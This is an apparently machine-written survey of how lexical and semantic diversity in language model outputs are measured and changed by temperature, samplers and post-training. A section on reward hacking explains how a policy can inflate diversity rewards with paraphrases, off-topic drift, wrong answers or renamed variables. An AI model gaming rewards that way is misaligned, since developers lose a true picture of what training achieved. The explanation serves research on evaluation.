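# Lexical and semantic diversity in language model outputs under optimization

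## Wording, content and the scores that measure variety

Diversity in language model outputs is the degree to which several responses to the same prompt differ. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software running the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the response ends, so the same prompt can produce a different response on every run. This is useful to someone who wants ten ideas for a party, or who has a program try a mathematics problem sixteen times in the hope of one right answer, but only if the ideas or attempts differ in more than wording.

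Researchers usually study output diversity in small batches of responses. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, sampled eight continuations of each conversation, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen responses per prompt. A batch can vary in form, content or both. Form diversity is variety in wording, syntax, notation or layout, and lexical diversity is the part that concerns wording. Content diversity, or semantic diversity, is variety in the meaning of the responses. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, separating sentence patterns and vocabulary from meaning.

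In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had crowdworkers write sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Another includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but the replies in the second all give the same answer.

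The usual scores measure content only indirectly. Each one computes a related quantity, such as word counts, token probabilities or distances between vectors, and researchers infer content from the result.

### Temperature and token entropy

Before sampling, the model computes a number $z_v$, the logit, for each token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$. Temperature, written $\tau$, enters when the software turns logits into probabilities:

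$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, and a high one flattens it so that unlikely tokens come up more often. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the candidates or teach the model anything new.

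Token entropy puts a number on how flat the distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

With natural logarithms, the three distributions above have entropies of 0.44 at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2. The maximum for three tokens is $\log 3$, or 1.10, reached when all three are equally probable. Researchers usually average $H$ over all the positions in a response. An entropy bonus is a term in the training objective that rewards higher $H$. It acts on the logits themselves and so changes the model permanently.

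Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the tokens, not on their meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Its token entropy is high at the first word, although both sentences mean the same thing.

### Scores from word overlap

Distinct-n grew out of a complaint about chatbots. Neural conversation models of the mid-2010s tended to answer almost any message with something safe. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found that four stock phrases, "I don't know" and "Oh my god" among them, made up 32% of the replies from a model they had trained on film subtitles. Their remedy was to stop choosing the reply $T$ that was most probable given the message $S$, and to subtract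 a penalty for replies that are probable whatever the message is. The system then picks the $T$ that maximises $\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To show the effect they counted different words and word pairs and divided by the total output. In its general form:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

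On the subtitle data, distinct-1 rose from 0.0056 to 0.0184. The values are small because Li and colleagues pooled the replies to about two thousand messages, and common words repeat often in a pool that large. Later work mostly computes the ratio within the responses to a single prompt, where values near 1 are normal.

Two results in the paper already suggested that its measure could mislead. When Li and colleagues added an older technique for picking mutually different replies, lexical diversity rose but semantic diversity did not, with replies such as "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know". On Twitter data, a phrase-based translation system used as a chatbot had nearly twice the distinct-1 of their best model (0.098 against 0.051), yet human judges preferred their model's replies.

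Length is a further nuisance. Long texts repeat words, so distinct-n falls as responses grow. Expectation-adjusted distinct-n, or EAD, corrects for this by dividing the number of different sequences $U$ by the number one would expect from $T$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Small choices in preparing the data can matter as much as the formula. Kang and colleagues remove exact duplicates from a batch before scoring it, so eight copies of "They left" score 2/2 on distinct-1 instead of 2/16.

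Self-BLEU has its origin in machine translation, where BLEU measures how far a candidate translation overlaps with human ones. For each length $n$ up to some $N$, often 4, BLEU takes the share $p_n$ of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in a reference text. It then forms the geometric mean of these shares and multiplies by a factor $B$ that lowers the score of candidates that are too short:

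$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right)$$

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned this measure on the generator's own output. They were testing text generators that learn by trying to fool a classifier, and such generators often suffer mode collapse, which means that they shrink to a small family of near-identical sentences. Self-BLEU scores each output $y_i$ with the other outputs as its references and takes the average over all $K$ outputs:

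$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{BLEU}\left(y_i, \{y_j\}_{j \neq i}\right)$$

Self-BLEU measures how much a model's outputs overlap with each other, so a lower score means more varied wording. In one comparison, LeakGAN produced the sentences closest to held-out image captions, but its self-BLEU for sequences of up to four words was 0.848, compared with 0.583 for a plain next-word model. A quality score alone would not have shown that LeakGAN was far more repetitive.

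Self-BLEU compares each output with all the others, so a larger batch creates more chances of overlap and raises the score. Some researchers average BLEU over pairs of outputs instead, and values from different papers are rarely comparable. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) averages over pairs and also compares equal numbers of model outputs and human texts.

Both scores are still used well beyond chatbots, sometimes to support conclusions they can't justify. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports mainly distinct-1, together with a relative of self-BLEU based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It interprets a low value of this second measure as more diverse "reasoning structures". But the measure compares only words, so the same solution reworded sentence by sentence would also count as diverse.

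### Scores that aim at meaning

An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes from a text, with the aim that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Karouzos and colleagues define semantic diversity as the average distance between the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of a batch:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so $D$ runs from 0 for identical responses to about 1 for unrelated ones. Tevet and Berant noted that any measure of similarity between two sentences can be turned into a diversity score by averaging it over all pairs and flipping the sign.

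The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different responses. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K \times K$ matrix of cosines divided by $K$. The score ranges from 1, when all responses are identical, to $K$, when their embeddings are all at right angles to each other. Because embedding distance and the Vendi score are computed from the same cosines, agreement between them doesn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

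Similarity between embeddings is an imperfect measure of similarity in meaning, because embeddings also reflect topic, style and vocabulary. For example, many embedding models place "The talks succeeded" close to "The talks failed", which shares its subject and most of its words.

Grouping by meaning avoids distances altogether. Kuhn and colleagues sort sampled answers into semantic clusters, groups of outputs that say the same thing. Their test is entailment in both directions: two answers belong together if, given the question, each one implies the other. A classifier makes that decision for each new answer against one member of each existing cluster, and an answer that matches none opens a new one. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters:

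$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 over both strings and meanings. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the two Paris answers merge into one cluster with probability 0.9, and the entropy over meanings (semantic entropy) drops to 0.33. If the probabilities are unavailable, one can instead use the share of samples in each cluster, a variant that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) lists as cluster-assignment entropy.

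Mutual implication suits short factual answers but is much too strict for stories, where changing a character's name breaks it. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, therefore ask whether a user who has seen one response would benefit from seeing the other. By that standard, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same story. Their score is the number of groups of equivalent responses among $k$ samples. They group the responses with a classifier that was trained on their own annotations and agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs. A judge model, which is a language model that rates or groups another model's outputs, can do the same job without special training. With either method, the grouping rule determines what counts as "different content", so readers can learn little from the number of groups without knowing the rule.

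### A worked example

Three batches of two-word replies are enough to show how the scores differ. The self-BLEU column uses only single words because the replies are too short to contain the usual four-word sequences.

| Batch | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU (single words) | Groups by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not much", "Very little", "Hardly anything" | 6/6 | 3/3 | 0 | 1 |
| "They met", "They fought", "They left" | 4/6 | 3/3 | 0.5 | 3 |
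| "Copper seldom", "Lantern sideways", "Mustard orbit" | 6/6 | 3/3 | 0 | 3 |

The first batch has six words, all different, and makes one statement. The second also has six words, but "They" occurs three times, so it describes three different events with only four different words. Its self-BLEU is 0.5 because half the words in each "They" reply recur in another reply. Both word scores rate the batch with one meaning as more varied than the batch with three. Distinct-2 is the same for both batches because no pair of words repeats in either.

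The random words get a perfect score on every wording measure. Grouping by meaning also counts them as diverse, because no fragment implies another and each therefore forms its own group. Neither kind of score measures whether the text makes sense, so a diversity score needs to be paired with a check on quality.

### Reinforcement learning fine-tuning

Most attempts to increase diversity through training take place during post-training, after developers have trained the base model to predict the next token. Post-training may use example answers, human preferences or reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model in reinforcement learning terms as a policy, a rule $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The policy produces responses,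 a reward function gives each a numerical score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The reward can come from several sources. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, for instance on whether it matches the known solution of a mathematics problem. A reward model is a separate model that scores the quality of the whole response, usually after training on pairs of responses where people chose the one they preferred. Judge models can also supply the reward.

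Many training runs add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The objective is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This penalty protects diversity less than one might expect. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over four answers. A policy that always gives one of the four pays only $\log 4$, about 1.4. A policy that always gives an answer to which the reference assigned one chance in ten thousand pays 9.2. Giving up variety is cheap, and saying something the reference model would hardly ever say is expensive. Some runs leave the penalty out; the Olmo 3 "Think" model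 that Karouzos and colleagues studied is an example.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the method behind many of the experiments on diversity. For each prompt it draws a group of responses and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of the rest. If two of four responses are correct under an outcome reward, the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 give $A_i$ values of +1, +1, −1, −1. The two correct responses get the same value whether they use the same method or different ones. If all four are correct, every $A_i$ is zero and the reward provides no signal. The usual way to encourage diversity is to change the reward to $r_i + \lambda d_i$, where $d_i$ measures how much response $i$ differs from the rest of its group. Almost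 any score described above can serve as $d_i$.

Papers on reasoning often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. From $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 16 samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73. Models that differ widely in accuracy on one try can score about the same when given more tries. On a set of grade-school word problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time on one try and the Think model 93%, but both reached 94–97% within sixteen tries.

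Pass@k is sensitive to diversity but does not measure it. Sixteen copies of one correct solution get a pass@16 of 1. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question scores almost as high, because all sixteen guesses are wrong only about once in 65,000 attempts.

### When a score becomes a reward

Reward hacking means raising a reward score without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Yang and colleagues retell the standard example of a boat-racing game in which the program earned points for collecting items and circled one small area collecting them forever instead of finishing the race. They also report a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that when a method picks among a model's outputs by an imperfect score, true performance first improves and then declines as the method optimizes the score harder.

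A diversity score is open to the same failure even if it ranks ordinary outputs well. In ordinary texts, wording and content tend to vary together, because people who have different things to say mostly use different words, but this pattern breaks down in texts that aren't ordinary. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, observed this without any training. When they compared pairs of batches of fluent sentences, self-BLEU agreed with a judge model on which batch was more diverse in 73.5% of cases. For nonsensical or scrambled sentences, agreement fell to 27.6%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Shuffling the words within each sentence raised distinct-4 from 93.04 to 99.94 on a scale of 100.

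Training with a bonus for lexical diversity can favor texts that vary in wording but not in content. Suppose a policy answers the question about the missed twenty minutes with "Not much" three times, for a distinct-1 of 2/6, and the reward now includes a bonus for distinct-1. The policy can reach 6/6 with "Not much", "Very little" and "Hardly anything", or with "Not much", "Somebody died" and "Rain, mostly". Both sets earn the same bonus, but the other two terms in the objective favor the paraphrases. If little did happen, only the paraphrases keep the reward for a correct answer. They also already had a fair probability under the reference model, so the penalty for drift is small.

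A policy can game the other scores too. It can raise token entropy by spreading probability over interchangeable words, and embedding distance by drifting off topic. It can increase the number of semantic clusters by giving wrong answers, which differ from the right one and from each other. Giving the bonus only to correct responses prevents the policy from earning it with wrong answers or random words, but the policy can still earn it by repeating a correct solution with the variables renamed.

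## Raising the temperature, and testing the scores against people

Researchers can check a quality score by comparing it with human ratings of the same texts. In 2020 it was unclear whether people could rate diversity reliably, so Tevet and Berant tested diversity scores on sets of responses whose diversity they had controlled in advance. A "tester", which can be a person or a language model, receives a context $c$ and a setting $d$ and produces a set of responses $S_{c,d}$. A diversity score $m$ does well if $m(S_{c,d})$ rises whenever $d$ does. Tevet and Berant measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the score and the setting put the sets in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They tested human ratings of diversity in the same way.

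They ran two tests with the same three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a three-word opening from a film script. In the content test, $d$ was an instruction to crowdworkers about how much to vary the meaning of their responses. In the decoding test, $d$ was a model's temperature.

### The content test

Each crowdworker first wrote five responses to a context, making them as different as possible in content and structure, then picked one and reworded it five times without changing its meaning. This gave 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low for each task. The wording varies in both kinds of set, so a score that measures only wording should distinguish them poorly. Other crowdworkers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

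The table gives the correlations from both tests. The embedding rows use the average distance between vectors from Sentence-BERT, an embedding model published in 2019.

| Test | Score | Story endings | Reddit replies | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content | Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Content | Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
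| Decoding | Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Decoding | Sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Decoding | Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

In the content test, human ratings correlated most strongly with $d$ on every task and distinct-n most weakly. The correlations understate how well people did, because $d$ has only two values here. Even a score that ranked every high-content set above every low-content set would correlate with $d$ at only about 0.87 (unless sets tied), so the human ratings' 0.85 for story endings is nearly perfect. Tevet and Berant also looked for the cutoff on each score that best separated high-content from low-content sets. The best cutoff on human ratings sorted 95% of the story sets correctly, compared with 90% for embeddings, 77% for distinct-n and 50% for guessing.

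Distinct-n did better than guessing because, as Tevet and Berant remark, people can hardly express five different ideas without changing the words.

People also had trouble separating form from content. When Tevet and Berant asked raters specifically about the form of Reddit replies, the ratings still correlated at 0.56 with the content class, not far below the 0.67 for ratings of content. A human diversity rating therefore mixes the two, although content seems to weigh more.

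To build a harder test, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets in the same way and published them as McDiv, a benchmark for scores of content diversity. Half of these form a subset, McDiv nuggets, in which distinct-n does not predict content diversity. To create it, they sorted the sets by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of sets with high and low content diversity from each group. On story endings, the correlation between sentence-embedding scores and content diversity fell from 0.75 on McDiv to 0.63 on the subset, so part of the higher correlation had come from differences in wording. On the same task, human ratings of 200 sets from the subset reached a correlation of 0.78.

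### Paraphrases and nonsense

All the sets in McDiv are at least competent English, but Zhang and colleagues' study of commonsense generation included sets that are not. The task is to write a plausible sentence containing certain words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". They had models write four sentences per word list, then made altered versions of each set. In some versions, they replaced one or two sentences with paraphrases. In others, they made the sentences grammatical but absurd, shuffled the nouns, or shuffled all the words.

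Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge diversity. They first asked it to pick the more diverse of two sets, and it chose whichever came second in 87% of cases. They then had it score each set separately from 1 to 5 and averaged five runs. On 70 pairs of sets, these scores agreed with trained human annotators 80.6% of the time. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so the figure could hardly have been much higher.

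For sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU on sequences of up to three words matched the judge's choice of set in 48.4% of pairs, which is about chance. Distinct-4 matched it in 64.0% and a Vendi score computed from embeddings in 80.7%. Paraphrases explain much of the gap. When two of the four sentences were paraphrases of the other two, distinct-4 fell only from 93.0 to 90.9 on a scale of 100, while the average embedding distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbor fell from 20.1 to 3.1. On another dataset, where models explain why a statement makes no sense, word scores and embedding scores did about equally well, all agreeing with the judge in 74% to 77% of cases.

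Word scores were also very high for random text. The diversity score based on self-BLEU (100 minus the overlap) rose from 79.5 for the original sentences to 96.8 after Zhang and colleagues shuffled all the words. The average embedding distance between sentences was less sensitive to shuffling, but it rose from 26.8 to 42.0 when the sentences were grammatical nonsense. A larger embedding distance is therefore weak evidence of richer content unless someone has checked that the text makes sense. This is a particular problem for temperature experiments, because high temperatures produce a lot of nonsense.

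### The decoding test

In the decoding test, Tevet and Berant raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 in 100 equal steps and sampled ten responses per context at each step. MASS, a 2019 model that they had trained further on each task, wrote the story endings and the Reddit replies. GPT-2 large, also from 2019, completed the three-word openings.

One of the stories runs as follows. John wakes up to a burning smell, goes outside, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. These are some of the endings:

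| Temperature | Endings |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | "It was a fire." (seven of ten); "It was a minor fire and they put it out." |
| 0.8 | "They arrived and put out the fire."; "It turned out to be a fire."; "It was a scary place to live." |
| 1.1 | "It turned out to be a mechanic."; "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." |

At a temperature of 0.8 there is a little new content, such as the arrival of the fire brigade. At 1.1 there are many new words, but several of the endings are ungrammatical or make no sense.

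Distinct-n tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did on all three tasks. Tevet and Berant inferred that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. People had been much better than distinct-n at detecting differences in content, so if temperature mainly changed content, their ratings should also have tracked it more closely.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because the human correlations are still high, between 0.69 and 0.81, so people did perceive more diversity as the temperature rose. Noise in the ratings could also explain the gap. Distinct-n is an exact count, whereas human ratings vary from person to person, and random error lowers a correlation. If noise made up 20% of the variance in the averaged ratings, a true correlation of 0.90 would be measured as about 0.80.

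An experiment in Tevet and Berant's appendix supports this explanation. Raters judged which of two sets generated at different temperatures was more diverse, instead of rating one set at a time. The gap between raters and distinct-n nearly disappeared. The raters' judgments correlated with the temperature difference at 0.87, 0.89 and 0.89 on the three tasks, compared with 0.88, 0.86 and 0.91 for distinct-n.

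Raters may also be biased against bad text. In pilot runs, they gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters judge the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality, but it's hard to know how well that worked on endings like the ones at temperature 1.1. The choice of correlation measure also matters. For Reddit replies, the linear correlation with temperature was 0.77 for human ratings and only 0.60 for a score based on shared word sequences, because the word score was already close to its maximum at low temperatures.

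Some of the evidence favors Tevet and Berant. Embedding distance, which involves no human raters, also tracked temperature less closely than distinct-n on every task. However, a rank correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how far. The decoding test shows that wording follows temperature very reliably, but measuring how much content changes requires a direct count.

### Counting content at higher temperatures

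For *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) had GPT-4o propose ten fitness products in each of 99 separate sessions, for a total of 990 ideas. GPT-4o then sorted every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product type. The three lists had 28 categories in total, which gave 810 possible combinations.

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories used from 22 to 23 and the number of combinations from 89 to 97. There are only 28 categories, so the first count could not rise much, and the number of combinations is more informative. The same number of human ideas covered 209 combinations, so the higher temperature closed about 7% of the gap. At 2.0 the output was so often garbled that Deng and colleagues could not categorize it.

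Karouzos and colleagues found a similar effect when they sampled a base model at temperatures 1.0 and 0.6. At 0.6, a length-corrected version of distinct-n was 18% lower, embedding distance was 11% lower, and a score based on whether responses imply one another was only 3% lower. The three scores have different scales, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. When they lowered the temperature, they also loosened another sampling limit, top-p (explained below), from 0.7 to 0.95. That would have increased diversity, so the effect of temperature alone was probably larger.

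The clearest evidence on the other side comes from *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025), which found that higher temperatures reliably raised both the embedding distance between responses and the entropy over topics. The tasks were story endings, answers to questions, and open-ended items such as a random news report. The entropy result is harder to dismiss because GPT-4o assigns each output a label such as its topic, so rewording an article about science does not add a topic.

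Yun and colleagues also offer a possible reason why Deng and colleagues saw so little change. Chat systems wrap each prompt in a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Raising the temperature added much less diversity with the template than with the bare instruction. The template also lowered diversity at a fixed temperature. For story endings by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1.0, the average embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o as a chat model, so one would expect temperature to have less effect.

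Temperature visibly affects content when the answer is a single word, since there is little room for paraphrase. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave three models 490 cue words, 100 times each, and asked for the first words that came to mind. Given "beach", a person might answer "sand". The table shows the average number of different first answers per cue. For 100 human participants, the average was 38.4.

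| Model | Temperature 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

At temperature 2.0, Mistral gave nearly as many different answers as people did, but many of the answers added by raising the temperature were ones that people rarely or never gave. Rodriguez and colleagues scored each answer by how common it was among the human participants, with 0 as the average for the different human answers to a cue. The average score of Mistral's different answers fell from 1.36 at temperature 0.3 to −0.34 at 2.0.

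Qwen hardly reacted at all, and the definition of temperature explains why. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{p_\tau(a)}{p_\tau(b)} = \exp\left(\frac{z_a - z_b}{\tau}\right)$$

If the most likely token's logit is 2 higher than the next token's, the odds between them are about 7 to 1 at temperature 1 and 3 to 1 at temperature 2. If it is 10 higher, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1 and 148 to 1 at temperature 2. The same increase in temperature can therefore make one model's outputs much more varied and leave another's almost unchanged.

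*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that raising the temperature increased diversity, in tests between 0.2 and 2.0. However, having a model think in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 worked about as well as having it think in English at 2.0.

### When the text falls apart

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other for 200 rounds without a set topic, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different words in the conversations about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. But the embedding distance between the start of a conversation and its later stages fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini. The distance between separate conversations also fell,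 from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini.

Kong and colleagues warn against concluding that high temperatures destroy content diversity. Conversations usually moved furthest from their starting point at intermediate temperatures. At 2.0, the transcripts contained strings of unrelated words, scraps of code and fragments of several languages. An embedding model probably assigns similar embeddings to long stretches of such text, whatever words they contain. Kong and colleagues checked their embedding distances against two judge models and found rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 between distance and judged similarity, but they only used conversations at the default temperature of 0.9. In the commonsense study, absurd sentences had increased embedding distance. Since nonsense can raise or lower the measure, embedding distances at temperature 2.0 are weak evidence about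 content diversity.

Lexical diversity can also rise as text becomes nonsensical, and this happens at lower temperatures than one might expect. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared the vocabulary of generated and human texts. Lexical diversity was below the human level at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 and close to it at 1.0. Between 1.1 and 1.3, it exceeded the human level as the text became nonsensical.

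A higher temperature does not change every aspect of form. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measured vocabulary within 100-word stretches of English and Czech text. Vocabulary was at least as varied at temperature 1 as at 0 for every model except DeepSeek in Czech, though some Anthropic models were close to human texts at both settings. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference between the two temperatures across a broad set of stylistic features. Both studies measured features of individual texts, not differences between several answers to one prompt. Still, they suggest that when temperature changes form, it mainly changes word choice.

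A small calculation shows why a slight increase in temperature can make coherent text incoherent. Suppose a model has one sensible next token and 100,000 unsuitable ones, each 25 logits behind. At temperature 1, it picks an unsuitable token about once in 700,000 draws. At 1.5 this happens about once in 170 draws, and at 2.0 in 27% of them. Each unsuitable token is still unlikely at 2.0, but their probabilities add up. Any unsuitable token the model picks also becomes part of the text it continues from, which makes further errors more likely.

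### Nucleus sampling and min-p

The usual remedy is truncation: the software removes the least likely tokens before each draw. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) describes the main rules. Top-k sampling, which dates from 2018, keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. This is crude, since sometimes only two tokens make sense and sometimes hundreds do. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, followed in 2019 and adapts to the situation. It keeps the smallest set of tokens $V'$ whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value $p$:

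$$\sum_{v \in V'} p(v) \geq p$$

With $p = 0.9$, the nucleus may contain one token in the middle of a familiar phrase and hundreds at the start of a sentence.

Tevet and Berant repeated their decoding test with the nucleus sampling threshold $p$ in place of temperature and got a similar pattern, with correlations for distinct-n of 0.69, 0.84 and 0.84 on the three tasks. Top-k controlled diversity poorly, with a correlation of only 0.20 on story endings. Widening the nucleus added little variety to the endings of one story, in which Jake gets drunk the night before a meeting and wakes up badly hung over. At $p = 0.64$, all ten endings were "He missed his meeting." At $p = 1$, which removes no tokens, seven of the ten endings were still that sentence.

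Nucleus sampling works less well at high temperatures because it chooses the nucleus from the flattened distribution. In the example with 100,000 unsuitable tokens, the sensible token has a probability of only 0.73 at temperature 2, so a nucleus with a total probability of 0.9 includes about 63,000 of the unsuitable ones.

Min-p sampling, which Minh Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2024, is an attempt to fix this. As *Control the Temperature* (2025) explains, it compares each token with the most probable one and keeps only those that reach a set fraction of its probability:

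$$p(v) \geq p_{\text{base}} \cdot \max_{u} p(u)$$

This keeps every token whose logit is within $\tau \log(1/p_{\text{base}})$ of the highest. For $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$, the limit is 2.3 logits at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2, so the tokens 25 logits below the highest are excluded at both temperatures.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p gave better and more diverse text than other samplers, and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected their paper for a talk in 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the evidence and rejected the claim. In the original human study, 53 people scored the quality and diversity of texts at temperatures 1, 2 and 3. Nguyen and colleagues compared min-p only with nucleus sampling and left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data.

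Schaeffer and colleagues restored those scores and tested min-p against both alternatives, for quality and for diversity, at each temperature. Five of the twelve comparisons favored min-p at the usual 5% threshold. Because running twelve tests raises the chance of a false positive, they then applied a stricter threshold of about 0.4% per test. At that threshold, min-p had significantly better quality than plain sampling at temperature 3, but no significant advantage in any other comparison, including all six for diversity.

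After this criticism, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study with longer texts and different settings. Min-p again came out ahead in some conditions, such as temperature 2 in the setting meant for high diversity. But raters gave min-p lower scores there, on both diversity and quality, than at temperature 1 in the same setting. The lower diversity scores may again partly reflect the bias against badly written text.

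Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the samplers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using 31 temperatures and up to six settings per sampler. When each sampler had the same number of tries to find its best setting, min-p did no better than the others, except on two of twelve models under one prompt format. These results are weak evidence about diversity because GSM8K measures only whether answers are correct. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that min-p may help somewhat at high temperatures, where all the samplers do worse than at ordinary temperatures.

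Published temperatures are also hard to compare because software can apply temperature before or after truncation. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that the order matters for nucleus sampling and min-p but not for top-k. If truncation comes first, as it does by default in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, a high temperature can only redistribute probability among tokens that were already plausible. Nguyen and colleagues truncated before applying temperature in their original human study and after it in their second, so a temperature of 3 meant something different in each.

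Newer samplers keep text usable at higher temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports that a judge model preferred its sampler's answers in 52.8% of comparisons even at temperature 10. That result measures quality, not diversity. A sampler can keep text coherent at any temperature by allowing very few tokens, but then raising the temperature adds little diversity.

Some recent models no longer let users adjust the temperature. Deng and colleagues could not repeat their temperature test on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which has no temperature parameter. According to documentation from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Users who want more varied answers from these models have to change the prompt.

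## Base and post-trained models: when the two kinds of diversity move apart

Unlike temperature, post-training changes the model itself. It affects most users because chatbots and coding assistants run on post-trained models. Ordinary post-training does not reward diversity, so any change in diversity is a side effect.

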